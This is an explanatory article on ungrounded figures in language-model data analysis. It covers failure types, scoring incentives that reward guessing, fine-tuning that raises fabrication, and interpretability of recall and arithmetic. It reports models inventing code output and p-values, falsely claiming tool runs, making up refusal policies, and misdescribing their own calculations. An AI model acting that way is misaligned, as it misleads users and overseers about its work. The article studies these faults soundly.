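# Ungrounded numbers and reward hacking when language models do quantitative analysis

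## What counts as an ungrounded number in a data analysis

When a user gives a large language model a table or file and asks a question about it, the answer often contains figures. Readers naturally take these figures for results, but some come neither from the data nor from any calculation. An ungrounded number is a figure stated as a finding that nobody can trace to a value in the session or to a calculation actually run on such values. A number can be ungrounded even if it happens to be right.

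A small table is enough to show the difference. It lists the monthly revenue of one region:

| January | February | March | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 104 | 96 | 110 | 115 | missing |

The user asks how much revenue grew in the second quarter. First-quarter revenue was 300, but the table has no figure for June, so we can't calculate the second-quarter total or its growth. We can compare the first two months of each quarter, in which revenue rose 10.3%, from 204 in January and February to 225 in April and May. Suppose the model instead answers "340, up 13%". The two figures are consistent with each other, since 340 is 13% above 300, but the total requires June revenue of 115, which isn't in the table.

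### How a figure gets into an answer

Language models handle text in tokens, short strings that are often whole words or parts of words. The model computes a probability for each possible next token given all the text so far, selects one, appends it and repeats. It learned those probabilities in pretraining, by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. It produces digits the same way. After "second-quarter revenue was", a number somewhat above 300 is a likely continuation, and nothing in the procedure itself checks whether there is a value for June. *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) also describes "snowballing", in which one badly chosen token spoils the rest of the sequence because later tokens build on it. Once the model has written "340", "up 13%" follows by correct arithmetic, so the consistency of an answer's numbers is weak evidence that they are right.

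The "text so far" is the session context, which consists of the instructions, the conversation, the loaded data and the output of code the model has run in one working session. It grows as the session goes on. If the user adds that June was 118, the second quarter totals 343, up 14.3%, and both figures are grounded even though the table still has no June figure. The session context does not include what the model retains from pretraining. That is stored in the model's weights, the numerical parameters that pretraining adjusted, normally without any record of where it was learned.

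A language model without tools can only write text, while an agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools, for example by running code and reading files. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) describes a cycle in which the agent makes a decision, receives feedback and updates its state. Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner built a simple version of this cycle for *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (2026). They loaded series of measurements into a data frame, a table that Python code can query, and instructed the model to write code before answering. Their software ran the code and returned its output, including any error messages, to the model, which then wrote more code or answered. With the revenue table, the model might write a line of code that adds April and May. The Python interpreter then returns 225, which enters the session context, where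 the model can copy it. The code may still compute something other than what the user asked for, or the model may write a figure that differs from the output.

After pretraining, developers commonly train models further by reward. The model attempts many tasks, each attempt is graded, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the kinds of output that scored well more likely. The grade can come from a test with known answers, a person's preference or another model. It reflects only what the grader checks, so a grader that checks only the final figure gives an invented figure that happens to be correct the same credit as a computed one. This makes reward hacking possible, where a model scores well without doing the work the score is meant to measure.

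### True of the world, supported by the session

Whether a figure is true is a separate question from whether the session supports it, and the revenue table has examples of every combination. The 10.3% for April and May is both supported and true if the entries are accurate. The session doesn't support the total of 340, but that total is true if the accounts later show 115 for June. If they show 90, the total was 315, and 340 is both unsupported and false. If the user who reported 118 for June misremembered and the accounts show 108, the total of 343 follows correctly from the session but is wrong about the region.

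The usual word for such errors, hallucination, has covered both tests. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements, which is a test of truth. The older *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats hallucination as the opposite of faithfulness to a source, and warns that some researchers use "factuality" to mean agreement with the source while others mean agreement with the world. *FaithBench* (2024), a test set for summaries, gives the example of a passage that states that water has a smell. A summary of it that calls water odorless is a hallucination, even though water is odorless. For data analysis, it is most useful to define a hallucination as a plausible statement, presented as fact, that is false or unsupported by the material it is supposedly based on.

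Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two tests out formally. Let R be the reference material and c a single claim in an answer. R ⊨ c means that R provides sufficient evidence for c, and R ⊨ ¬c means that R contradicts c. The answer then counts as hallucinated

- under the test of support, if for some claim c, R ⊭ c;
- under the test of factual correctness, if for some claim c, R ⊨ ¬c, or c is a specific factual claim and is untrue.

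Lack of support is a weaker condition than contradiction. With the revenue table as R, "March revenue was 106" contradicts the reference, while "second-quarter revenue was 340" only lacks support. The verdicts depend on whether the test is for support or factual correctness. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions for factual correctness and compared the labels with those of automatic graders. Most of the language models used as graders agreed better with the people when instructed to judge factual correctness. When instructed to judge support, graders tended to reject true details that the short reference answers left out. This criticism of testing for support applies only to open questions. Valjakka and colleagues accept that support is often the intended test when a task supplies its own evidence, as summarisation does. Analysing a given data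 set is also such a task.

There is a serious case for judging a number by whether it is true rather than by whether the data support it, but support is the better test when the user can't easily check the answer elsewhere. In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) asked annotators to mark untrue statements, not unsupported ones, in basketball reports that programs had written from game statistics. One report announced the opponent in a team's next game, although the program had no information about that game. They call the sentence "pure hallucination" but would not count it as an error if the game took place as announced. They argue that users want truth and that annotators who know the sport can check it more easily than support in the data. Anyone can look up a basketball schedule, but a user who asks a model about second-quarter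 revenue usually has no second source open and can only examine the answer's support. A figure that is right by luck also gives the user no reason to trust the next one.

An estimate can also be grounded. April and May average 112.5; if June matched that average, the quarter would total 337.5, which is 12.5% above the first quarter. This estimate is grounded if the model runs the calculation and tells the user that June is assumed. The invented answer is close to the same figure, but a user who reads only "340, up 13%" can't tell whether the model calculated anything or that June is assumed.

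### Kinds of failure

Several different faults can put a bad figure into an answer about the same table.

| Kind | Answer | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled | "Second-quarter revenue was 352." | A company announcement in the training text |
| Invented | "340, up 13%." | None; the figure merely fits the pattern |
| Miscalculated | "April and May beat January and February by 12.3%." | The right inputs, 225 and 204, with an arithmetic slip |
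| Misread | "April and May beat January and February by 12.7%." | May's 115 taken for April's value too, making 230 |
| Mislabelled | "Second-quarter revenue grew 10.3%." | A correct two-month comparison under the wrong name |
| False claim of a run | "I ran the totals in Python: 10.3%." | No code ran, though the figure is right |

Recalled and invented figures can't be traced to anything in the session. A recalled figure can still be accurate, and some definitions of hallucination would exclude it. *HalluLens* (2025), another benchmark, measures hallucination as inconsistency with the user's input or the training data, so a figure faithfully reproduced from training would not count. For the user with the revenue table, that figure is still ungrounded. It may refer to another region or to accounts that the company has since corrected, and the user could not tell from the session.

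Invented numbers can be hard to spot because the surrounding work looks sound. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) examined conversations from 2023 and 2024 with a chat service that could not run code. One user pasted a table and asked for correlations and significance tests. The assistant wrote a suitable program, then made up its output, including p-values. Another user gave eleven numbers and asked which of them add up to 389. The assistant offered two sets: 30, 105, 248 and 6, and 248, 101, 26 and 14. Both sum to 389, so checking the addition would not have revealed that 6 and 14 were not among the user's numbers. The models in the study, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, are old, so these cases illustrate the fault but don't show how common it is now.

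A miscalculation starts from real inputs. In the same conversations, an assistant told a user that their neural network had 7,155,072 parameters, but the user ran the assistant's own counting script and got 6,565,536. When a model makes such an error doing arithmetic without a tool, the result is ungrounded because no calculation that anyone ran produces it.

Misread and mislabelled figures, by contrast, often do trace back to the session, but they come from the wrong cell or carry the wrong description. Thomson and Reiter discuss the sentence "Lou Williams scored 30 points and had 6 rebounds", in which both numbers are correct for a different player, Solomon Hill. In Brunello's example, a source gives the height of the Eiffel Tower as 330 metres, or 1,083 feet, and the answer gives it as 1,083 metres.

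Using code does not remove this fault, and can make it harder to notice. A program that adds April to June and skips the missing value returns 225, which looks like a 25% fall from 300. Every input is in the table and every step ran. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), a benchmark for agents that query data, concludes that agents typically select the right data but then fail to plan the computation or to implement it correctly. In one of its examples, an agent averages the average ratings of books when the question asks for the average of all reviews. If one book has a single review of 5 and another has 99 reviews averaging 3, the average of the averages is 4, while the average review is 3.02. Both calculations are correct, but only the second answers the question. A trace is therefore necessary for trusting a figure, but it does not show whether the figure is the one the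 user asked for.

Falsely claiming to have run something differs from all of these because the claim is about the work, and the figure itself may be correct. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, has a separate category for agents that claim an action absent from the session record. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested 13 models with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools, and found that between 0% and 42.5% of sessions, depending on the model, ended with a reported tool result although no tool had run. Much of this came from the software around the models. In 462 of the 469 sessions in which a commercial model made no tool call, the model had written its tool request and final answer together, and the software accepted the answer and ended the session before the tool could run. The rates therefore reflect both the model and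 the software. The method of checking also mattered: 63.4% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers passed a crude check for words from a reference text, but only 5.6% passed a check of the calls made and the values returned.

*AgentAM* (Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani, 2026) tested one model, Claude Opus 4.5, with and without tools that predict how metal powder melts under a laser. With the tools, the model reported the scored values faithfully. When the researchers removed the tools but kept the instructions, it fabricated tool calls or predictions in 80% of 725 runs. The instructions came from an agent that had tools, which may have encouraged the model to pretend, but with a neutral description of its role it still made unsupported predictions in 90% of requests. A model can also fabricate when it has a tool but the tool returns nothing usable, as happens for June in the revenue table. *Fabrication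 After Tool Failure* (Sethi and Kenzhebayev, 2026) forced that condition in 1,024 test items and found 14.10% of responses dishonest. Some asserted a value that the tool had not returned, and others declined to answer but cited a policy or technical limit that did not exist.

### Quantitative claims without digits

"Revenue was stable", "sales grew strongly" and "the two series move together" are claims about quantities, even though they contain no numbers. Thomson and Reiter's annotators found 418 errors in 21 basketball reports. Of these, 184 were wrong numbers and 80 were wrong words. The wrong words in their worked example include "strong" for a poor first half and "out-scored" for the team that was behind.

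A check that looks only for invented digits misses conclusions that the data don't support. Rechtorík and colleagues used a language model to judge their agents' reasoning on multiple-choice questions about time series. Values absent from both the data and the code output appeared in 0% of answers, after rounding. But among agents working through code alone, the judge flagged 33% of answers for misinterpreting computed results and 30% for relying on insufficient evidence. In one case, repeated syntax errors kept the code from ever running, and the agent went on to "assume that the correlation is positive", a finding with no basis in the data even though it contained no invented number. The percentages are approximate because the judge matched human labels 90.3% of the time on a trial set of only 36 answers, and the two people who labelled that set agreed only moderately.

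Vague words are also harder to prove wrong than figures. Revenue moved between 96 and 104 from January to March, which many analysts would call stable, but it rose 14.6% from March to April, which few would. The truth of "revenue was stable" therefore depends on the period and on how much movement counts as stable, and the sentence specifies neither. "Monthly revenue stayed within 4% of 100 from January to March" specifies both, so a reader can check it against the table.

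## Why training leads models to state numbers they do not know

A model may write "340" for a quarter with a missing month because 340 is a likely continuation of the text. This fault persists even though developers have plenty of accurate text and many tests with known answers. In September 2025, researchers from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology published a mathematical account of why. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised the argument and added experiments in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They argue that pretraining produces false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true, and that most of the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing.

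### Errors from error-free text

Pretraining is meant to produce a model whose probabilities match those of the language in general, including sentences that the training text does not contain. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that comes close to this match must produce false statements wherever it can't tell them from true ones. A model could avoid all errors by reciting true training text or by answering "I don't know" to everything, but its probabilities would then be a poor match for the language.

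Their proof compares writing with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Half the statements to sort come from true text, and half are random picks from all plausible false statements. Any language model can do the sorting. It assigns each statement a probability, and we count the statement as valid if that probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Let g be the share of false statements in what the model writes, and m the share of statements it sorts wrongly. Then

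g ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration. To find δ, take all the statements above the cut-off and compare the total probability the model gives them with their total probability in real text.

The factor of 2 arises because half the statements in the sorting task are true and half are false. When the model wrongly accepts a false statement, it writes that statement with a probability above 1/|E|. The statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the sorting task, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to g as to m. When the model wrongly rejects true statements, it has given each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of what it writes. But a calibrated model gives everything below the cut-off about as much total probability as real text does, and in real text all of that probability belongs to true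 statements. The rest of the model's probability below the cut-off must therefore go to false statements. True statements appear in the sorting task at half their real frequency, so the factor is again 2.

We can test the formula on a birthday that the training text never mentions. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are wrong. With no information, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, and so rejects them all. Rejection is correct for the wrong dates, which make up half the sorting task, but incorrect for the true date, which makes up the other half, so m = 0.5. No date is above the cut-off, so δ = 0. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picks dates at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%. Finished chat models make this kind of error too. OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday,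 telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

The bound is useful only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the training text. If the statements above the cut-off had too much or too little probability in total, multiplying all their probabilities by one factor and rescaling the rest would improve the fit. Once no small adjustment improves the fit, δ is therefore close to zero, provided the model is flexible enough to make such adjustments. Later training can increase δ. OpenAI gives the example of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by reward. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors but has a large δ.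 The theorem therefore explains why a model makes errors when pretraining ends, but not why they remain after later training.

### Facts that appear only once

To use this bound, one has to know how often a model would sort statements wrongly. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues replace that rate with something one could count in the training text. They assume that each question has a single right answer, drawn at random from a list of equally likely ones and independently of every other question. The training text either answers a question correctly or declines to answer it. Take N training examples, and let s be the number of questions that they answer exactly once, divided by N. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

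g ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

The bound depends on facts the model has seen once because their frequency indicates how much the training text has left out. This estimate uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose that we sample 100 sentences about company revenue, and 20 of them concern a company that no other sentence in the sample mentions. Turing's method estimates that about 20% of further sentences will concern companies absent from the sample. A calibrated model has to guess about these missing companies, even if it has memorised the facts it saw once.

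In OpenAI's summary of the result, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data. The full formula includes corrections that weaken this bound for small samples. For a perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0), they reduce the 20% to 7.7% with a million training examples and to 18.0% with 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that, when the training set is large, such a model can keep its error rate to about the share of facts that appear exactly once, so under these assumptions the bound is close to the best possible.

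Many figures in business and science are more like birthdays than like the capitals of countries. Training text repeats capitals so often that s is near zero and models rarely get them wrong. News reports, filings and databases likewise repeat the annual revenue of a large listed company. But the June revenue of one of its regions, the noon reading of one sensor or the average result of one group in a small trial will usually appear in a single document, often a private one, and no rule that a model could learn from other text determines the digits. Some values are still more likely than others. A region that earned 300 in the first quarter is more likely to earn 340 in the second than 3,400, so the assumption of equally likely answers doesn't hold exactly. The first bound doesn't need that assumption, however, and knowing the likely range mainly helps the model produce a wrong figure that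 looks right.

Models also make errors for reasons other than the rarity of a fact. They have often invented references, even though few references should appear only once in the training text, since authors, universities and journals tend to mention the same publication many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. A model can also be unsuited to a task, however much text it has been trained on. Their example is an early type of language model that predicted each word from only the two words before it. To complete "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model must choose between "her mind" and "his mind" from the words "out of" alone. If the two beginnings are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time.

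### How scoring rewards a guess

Training after pretraining should remove these errors, and several techniques do reduce them. But developers usually compare models by accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, so "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. Of ten widely used benchmarks that OpenAI examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, though perhaps less than for a fair answer with an invented detail.

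Suppose a model can't find June's revenue and has a 20% chance of guessing it correctly. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Under this scoring, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. In that sense, guessing is a mild form of reward hacking.

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points. A guess with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make guessing pay only above a chosen confidence t, the examiner therefore sets L = t/(1 − t). At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, and the guess with a 20% chance earns 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2. (OpenAI's preprint misprints this penalty as 2.)

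| Confidence needed, t | Penalty, L | Average score of a guess with a 20% chance | Average score of a guess with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.0 | −1.0 |

"I don't know" scores 0 in every row. School exams have long used penalties like these. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can guess when an error would be harmless and abstain when it would be serious. They also want the benchmarks that developers already compete on to adopt this, because a few separate tests for hallucination would have little influence by comparison.

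OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

On accuracy, o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini by two percentage points, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of just 0.05 points per wrong answer would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. When gpt-5-thinking-mini answers, it is right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. Even so, with a penalty of 1 point, it would average −0.04 points per question, slightly worse than refusing every question. The comparison shows that accuracy alone can hide a large difference in wrong answers, but it doesn't show what made o4-mini guess so often, because the models differ in more than their willingness to guess.

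Kalai and colleagues tested the incentive more directly. They gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models and added a safeguard. The model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that the two answers disagreed. The table gives average scores per question, first by plain accuracy with no scoring rule in the prompt, and then with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, stated in the prompt.

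| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score with announced penalty | Same, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced wrong answers for every model, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the researchers announced the penalty, the safeguard improved every score. Announcing the penalty also changed how the models answered. Without the safeguard, Grok 4 averaged 0.02 when the researchers applied the penalty without mentioning it and 0.22 when they announced it. But the models still guessed too much. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing. Kalai and colleagues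 ran each model at its default settings, so the results are not a fair ranking of the models.

### Objections and replies

Vempala, one of the four researchers, called OpenAI's argument "entirely theoretical" when introducing it in a talk. The 2026 experiments test the part about scoring. Kalai and colleagues also cite a separate study by Miao and Kearns that largely confirms the predicted link between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination.

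Several writers, among them Xu and colleagues in 2024, have argued that hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI replies that this is true only of calibrated pretrained models. A program that answers only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know", would never hallucinate. The reply is correct, but such a program is of little use outside its database. Kleinberg and Mullainathan, and later Kalavasis and colleagues, proved for broad classes of languages that a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce some of the valid text. Giving up breadth to avoid errors is less of a problem for someone analysing one revenue table than for a general chatbot, because most questions about the table concern a limited set of values.

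OpenAI argues that larger models and web search will not solve the problem, because some questions have no available answer for any model and accuracy scoring rewards a guess whenever a search fails. A larger model could not recover the missing June figure, for example, because nobody recorded it. A model also does not need to be large to recognise that it lacks an answer. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can simply say that it doesn't know, while a model that knows some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

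Kalai and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their proposal. Users rarely announce a penalty for errors, so a model that abstains appropriately when told the penalty may not do so in ordinary use. Sorting every answer into right, wrong or no answer is also crude, especially for numbers. If revenue was 343, 340 and 3,400 count as equally wrong, and "probably between 330 and 350" does not clearly fit any category.

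The weakest part of the argument is the step from scores to training. OpenAI concedes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations, but argues that developers choose data, methods and models by their scores and so end up with models that guess. This is plausible, but the experiments show only that a useful safeguard would lose points, not that any developer dropped one for that reason. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate than o4-mini.

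### One model before and after training on financial text

Training can also lead a model to invent more even when no score rewards guessing. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, studied fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on examples from one field. They started with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small model with 7 billion parameters that already follows instructions. They trained one version on 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing, such as summaries and lists of key points. For another version, they added 500 questions and answers about financial concepts and 2,000 calculation exercises. Both versions learned by imitating example answers.

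Each model then summarised 240 passages, of which 160 were synthetic and 80 came from 10-K filings, the annual reports that US companies submit to regulators. Half the passages contained absolute figures, such as revenue in dollars. The other half contained none, although some gave percentages. Li and Liu classified unsupported claims by how hard they are to detect:

- Overt: an amount with a currency marker, such as "USD 1.3 billion".
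- Covert-explicit: an amount without a marker, such as "3.3 billion".
- Covert-implicit: a claim about quantity without an absolute amount, such as "maintained stable debt levels", or an unsupported percentage.

A program searched the summaries for such claims and compared them with the source passages. The percentages below are shares of summaries with at least one flagged claim.

| Claims flagged | Original model | Finance-tuned | Finance and numeracy |
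|---|---|---|---|
| Overt, all passages | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| Overt, no absolute figures in source | 0.8% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| Overt, absolute figures in source | 11.7% | 69.2% | 91.7% |
| Covert-explicit, all passages | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% |
| Covert-implicit, all passages | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% |

The paper's abstract gives the last model's overt rate as 98%, but the detailed results list 218 of 240 summaries, which is 90.8%. The original model's rate of 5.4% doesn't match its count either, since 15 flagged summaries out of 240 would be 6.25%. This second mismatch matters little, because 14 of the 15 were summaries of 10-K passages that contained figures, and Li and Liu attribute those flags to the program failing to match amounts that the model had copied correctly from the source.

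Two people also labelled a sample of 50 outputs or 50 sets of outputs (the paper describes it both ways). Their agreement was high for overt claims but only moderate for covert-implicit ones.

Against the labels both people agreed on, the program missed 1.1% of overt fabrications and nearly half of covert ones. It wrongly flagged 13.0% of the outputs that had no overt fabrication. Most of what it flagged as covert-implicit fabrication in the original model's outputs was faithful rewording of the source, such as "remained stable". The covert rates are therefore too unreliable for close comparisons.

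The strongest evidence comes from the 120 passages without absolute figures, because any currency amount in a summary of those passages must be ungrounded. The original model included a currency amount in one summary, while the finance-tuned model did so in 116. In a separate test with ten examples per task, tuning raised automatic scores for extracting key points from 3.8 to 4.9 out of 5, but lowered those for summaries from 4.7 to 1.6.

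Li and Liu also conclude that numeracy training makes fabrication worse, but their evidence for this is narrower. After the added training, the overt rate fell from 96.7% to 90.0% where the source had no absolute figures, and from 90.0% to 85.0% on 10-K passages with figures. The overall increase comes entirely from the 80 synthetic passages with figures, where flagged summaries rose from 47 to 76. The matching fault probably doesn't explain that rise, since the program flagged none of the original model's summaries of the same passages. But the result may not extend to real reports, and it can't be attributed to the calculations alone because Li and Liu added the conceptual questions at the same time.

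The numeracy-trained model had also seen 3,500 examples rather than 1,000, so Li and Liu trained a control on 3,500 examples of financial writing only. The control's overt rate was 64.6%, 26.2 points below the numeracy-trained model's, and they conclude that the kind of data mattered more than the amount. However, on all 27 synthetic passages they inspected, the control repeated one sentence pattern until it reached the length limit, which left little room for invented figures. This lowered the control's rate, as Li and Liu accept, and therefore widened the 26.2-point gap, which they hold is unaffected.

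Many of the invented amounts recurred in summaries of unrelated passages. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the finance-tuned model's summaries, and "USD 1011 million" in 50% of the numeracy-trained model's. Neither appeared in any summary by the original model. One source passage gave 142% growth in a company's data-centre revenue but no dollar amounts. The original model repeated the 142%. The finance-tuned model instead reported revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of USD 1038 million. Li and Liu call this template injection and infer that the models memorised the values during tuning, although they did not trace the values to particular training examples.

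Li and Liu argue that tuning taught the model what a financial summary normally contains, but not to leave out what the source doesn't provide. Better arithmetic wouldn't correct that. A version tuned only on calculation exercises came within 1% of the right answer on 32% of 50 problems, compared with none for the original model, but the exercises never required it to decide whether a number belonged in the answer. Li and Liu tested one small model with one set of training examples, so the rates may not apply to larger models. They note that larger models might invent figures less often, or invent more believable ones that are harder to detect.

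## Where the figures in an answer come from: memory, unaided arithmetic and code

A model can take a figure from memorised training text, as Li and Liu's tuned models seem to have done with their invented amounts, but it can also calculate one. Suppose a user has told the model that June revenue was 118, and the model answers that second-quarter revenue was 343. It may have recalled the total from a company announcement, added the monthly revenues of 110, 115 and 118 without a tool, or run code that added them. The user sees 343 in each case, but each method can go wrong in different ways.

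### Memory

A model writes a long number as several tokens, and developers differ in how they divide it. Llama 2 treats every digit as a separate token. GPT-4 splits an unbroken run of digits into groups of up to three, starting from the left, so 48317 becomes 483 and 17. With a comma, 48,317 becomes 48, the comma and 317.

The model may have much better evidence for the first token of a number than for the rest. Suppose that many web pages give a town's population as "about 48,000" and only one gives the exact count, 48,317. The training text then strongly supports 48 as the first token but barely supports 317 as the last. If the model writes 48,250, it has recalled the 48 and made up the 250, and the correct 48 makes the whole figure more believable.

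Whether a model answers or says it doesn't know depends partly on internal signals that researchers have begun to identify. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a substitute for part of the model out of units called features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or rhyming words. They traced how these features influenced one another on the way to an answer, then strengthened or weakened them in the original model to check that its output changed as the trace predicted.

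Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognise. In the chat format it declines to answer, but when it simply continues a sentence about him without that format, it makes up a sport, pickleball. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, and that unfamiliar names strengthen further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress this group, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers artificially strengthened the known-answer features, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin. It sometimes answered the Jordan question with words such as "Hypothetical" after they weakened those features.

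This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact in question. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" when asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who did not write it. Some of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and the model declined to answer once the researchers suppressed them enough. It declined without intervention when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

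A model could make the same mistake when asked for one region's revenue at a famous company, because the company's name is familiar even if the figure is not. This is an inference, since the experiments concerned athletes and authors, not figures. The account of the mechanism is also incomplete. Strengthening the features for unknown names did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and the interventions often had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. They cite earlier work by Ferrando and colleagues, who used a related method and also found features for known and unknown entities that affect whether a model answers.

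### Arithmetic without a tool

The same team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates that the sum is near 92. In parallel, another group uses only the last digits, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two groups favour 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, then added the tens, as schools teach. The trace showed no such procedure. Lindsey and colleagues explain the mismatch by how the model learned each skill. Training shaped its internal method of adding to produce correct sums, but the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in the training text. So if a user asks how the model arrived at 343, a plausible description of a calculation is weak evidence that the model calculated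 anything.

The features for addition are also active when nobody has asked for a sum, so a year that looks like a recalled fact can be partly the result of a calculation. The researchers found the feature for "6 plus 9" active when the model had to predict the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model combined the volume number with features for the journal's founding date and reached 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

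This feature also activated on a table of a company's monthly costs that ends with 17,940, 26,880 and 35,820. The last value continues the column, since both steps are 8,940. (Lindsey and colleagues give the step as 8,970.) But in the first three months costs were exactly 30% of revenue, and at that rate the last value would be 35,880. So a number can continue its column and still break the rule behind the table. In the revenue table, a model could similarly continue from April's 110 and May's 115 to get 120 for the missing June.

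Longer numbers are harder, partly because models write from left to right while carrying works from right to left. Suppose two branches sold 2,748 and 3,256 units. On paper, we add from the right:

- 8 + 6 = 14, so we write 4 and carry 1.
- 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, so we write 0 and carry 1.
- 7 + 2 + 1 = 10, so we write 0 and carry 1.
- 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the total is 6,004.

A model that answers directly has to write the 6 first, but that digit depends on a carry that starts in the last column and passes through the two columns between. When the total is written without commas, GPT-4's first token must be 600 if the carry reaches the first column and 599 if it does not. Missing the first carry gives 5,994, which ends in the right digit and is within 0.2% of the right total, so neither a rough estimate nor a check of the last digit would expose the error.

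Later calculations can magnify such an error. If the branches sold 5,980 units last year and 6,004 this year, sales rose by 24, or 0.4%. The incorrect total of 5,994 would give a rise of 14, or 0.2%. An error of less than 0.2% in the total would therefore understate the growth by about 40%.

A model can make each step easier by writing out the intermediate results, which enter the session context. But every added step is another chance to make an error. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, all n steps are right with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, the probability that every step is right is 82% for 20 steps and 37% for 100. Real errors are not independent, because a model sometimes corrects an earlier error, and sometimes one wrong intermediate result makes everything after it wrong.

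### What running code fixes

Code removes arithmetic errors. If the model writes a line that adds 2,748 and 3,256, the Python interpreter returns 6,004, and it would add a million rows just as accurately. Errors can still come from the choices that the code implements.

Mathematica, a US policy research organisation, tested models on the American Community Survey, a large household survey by the US Census Bureau. The 35 tasks in *Trusting your LLM* (Dotter and Shao, 2026) had validated answers. In some tasks the models had to produce estimates about the population, and in others they had to estimate the effect of one thing on another. In one condition, the models could load the data and run Python code. In the other, they could do neither and had to rely on reasoning alone.

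In a shorter account of the test, also titled *Trusting your LLM* (Nigenda, Dotter and Burns, 2026), accuracy with code ranged from 75% to 92% across models on the descriptive tasks and varied more on the causal tasks. ChatGPT 5.1 got all the causal tasks right but made errors on the population estimates, which are often thought easier. Without data or code, the models' errors were often large enough to change a decision-maker's conclusion.

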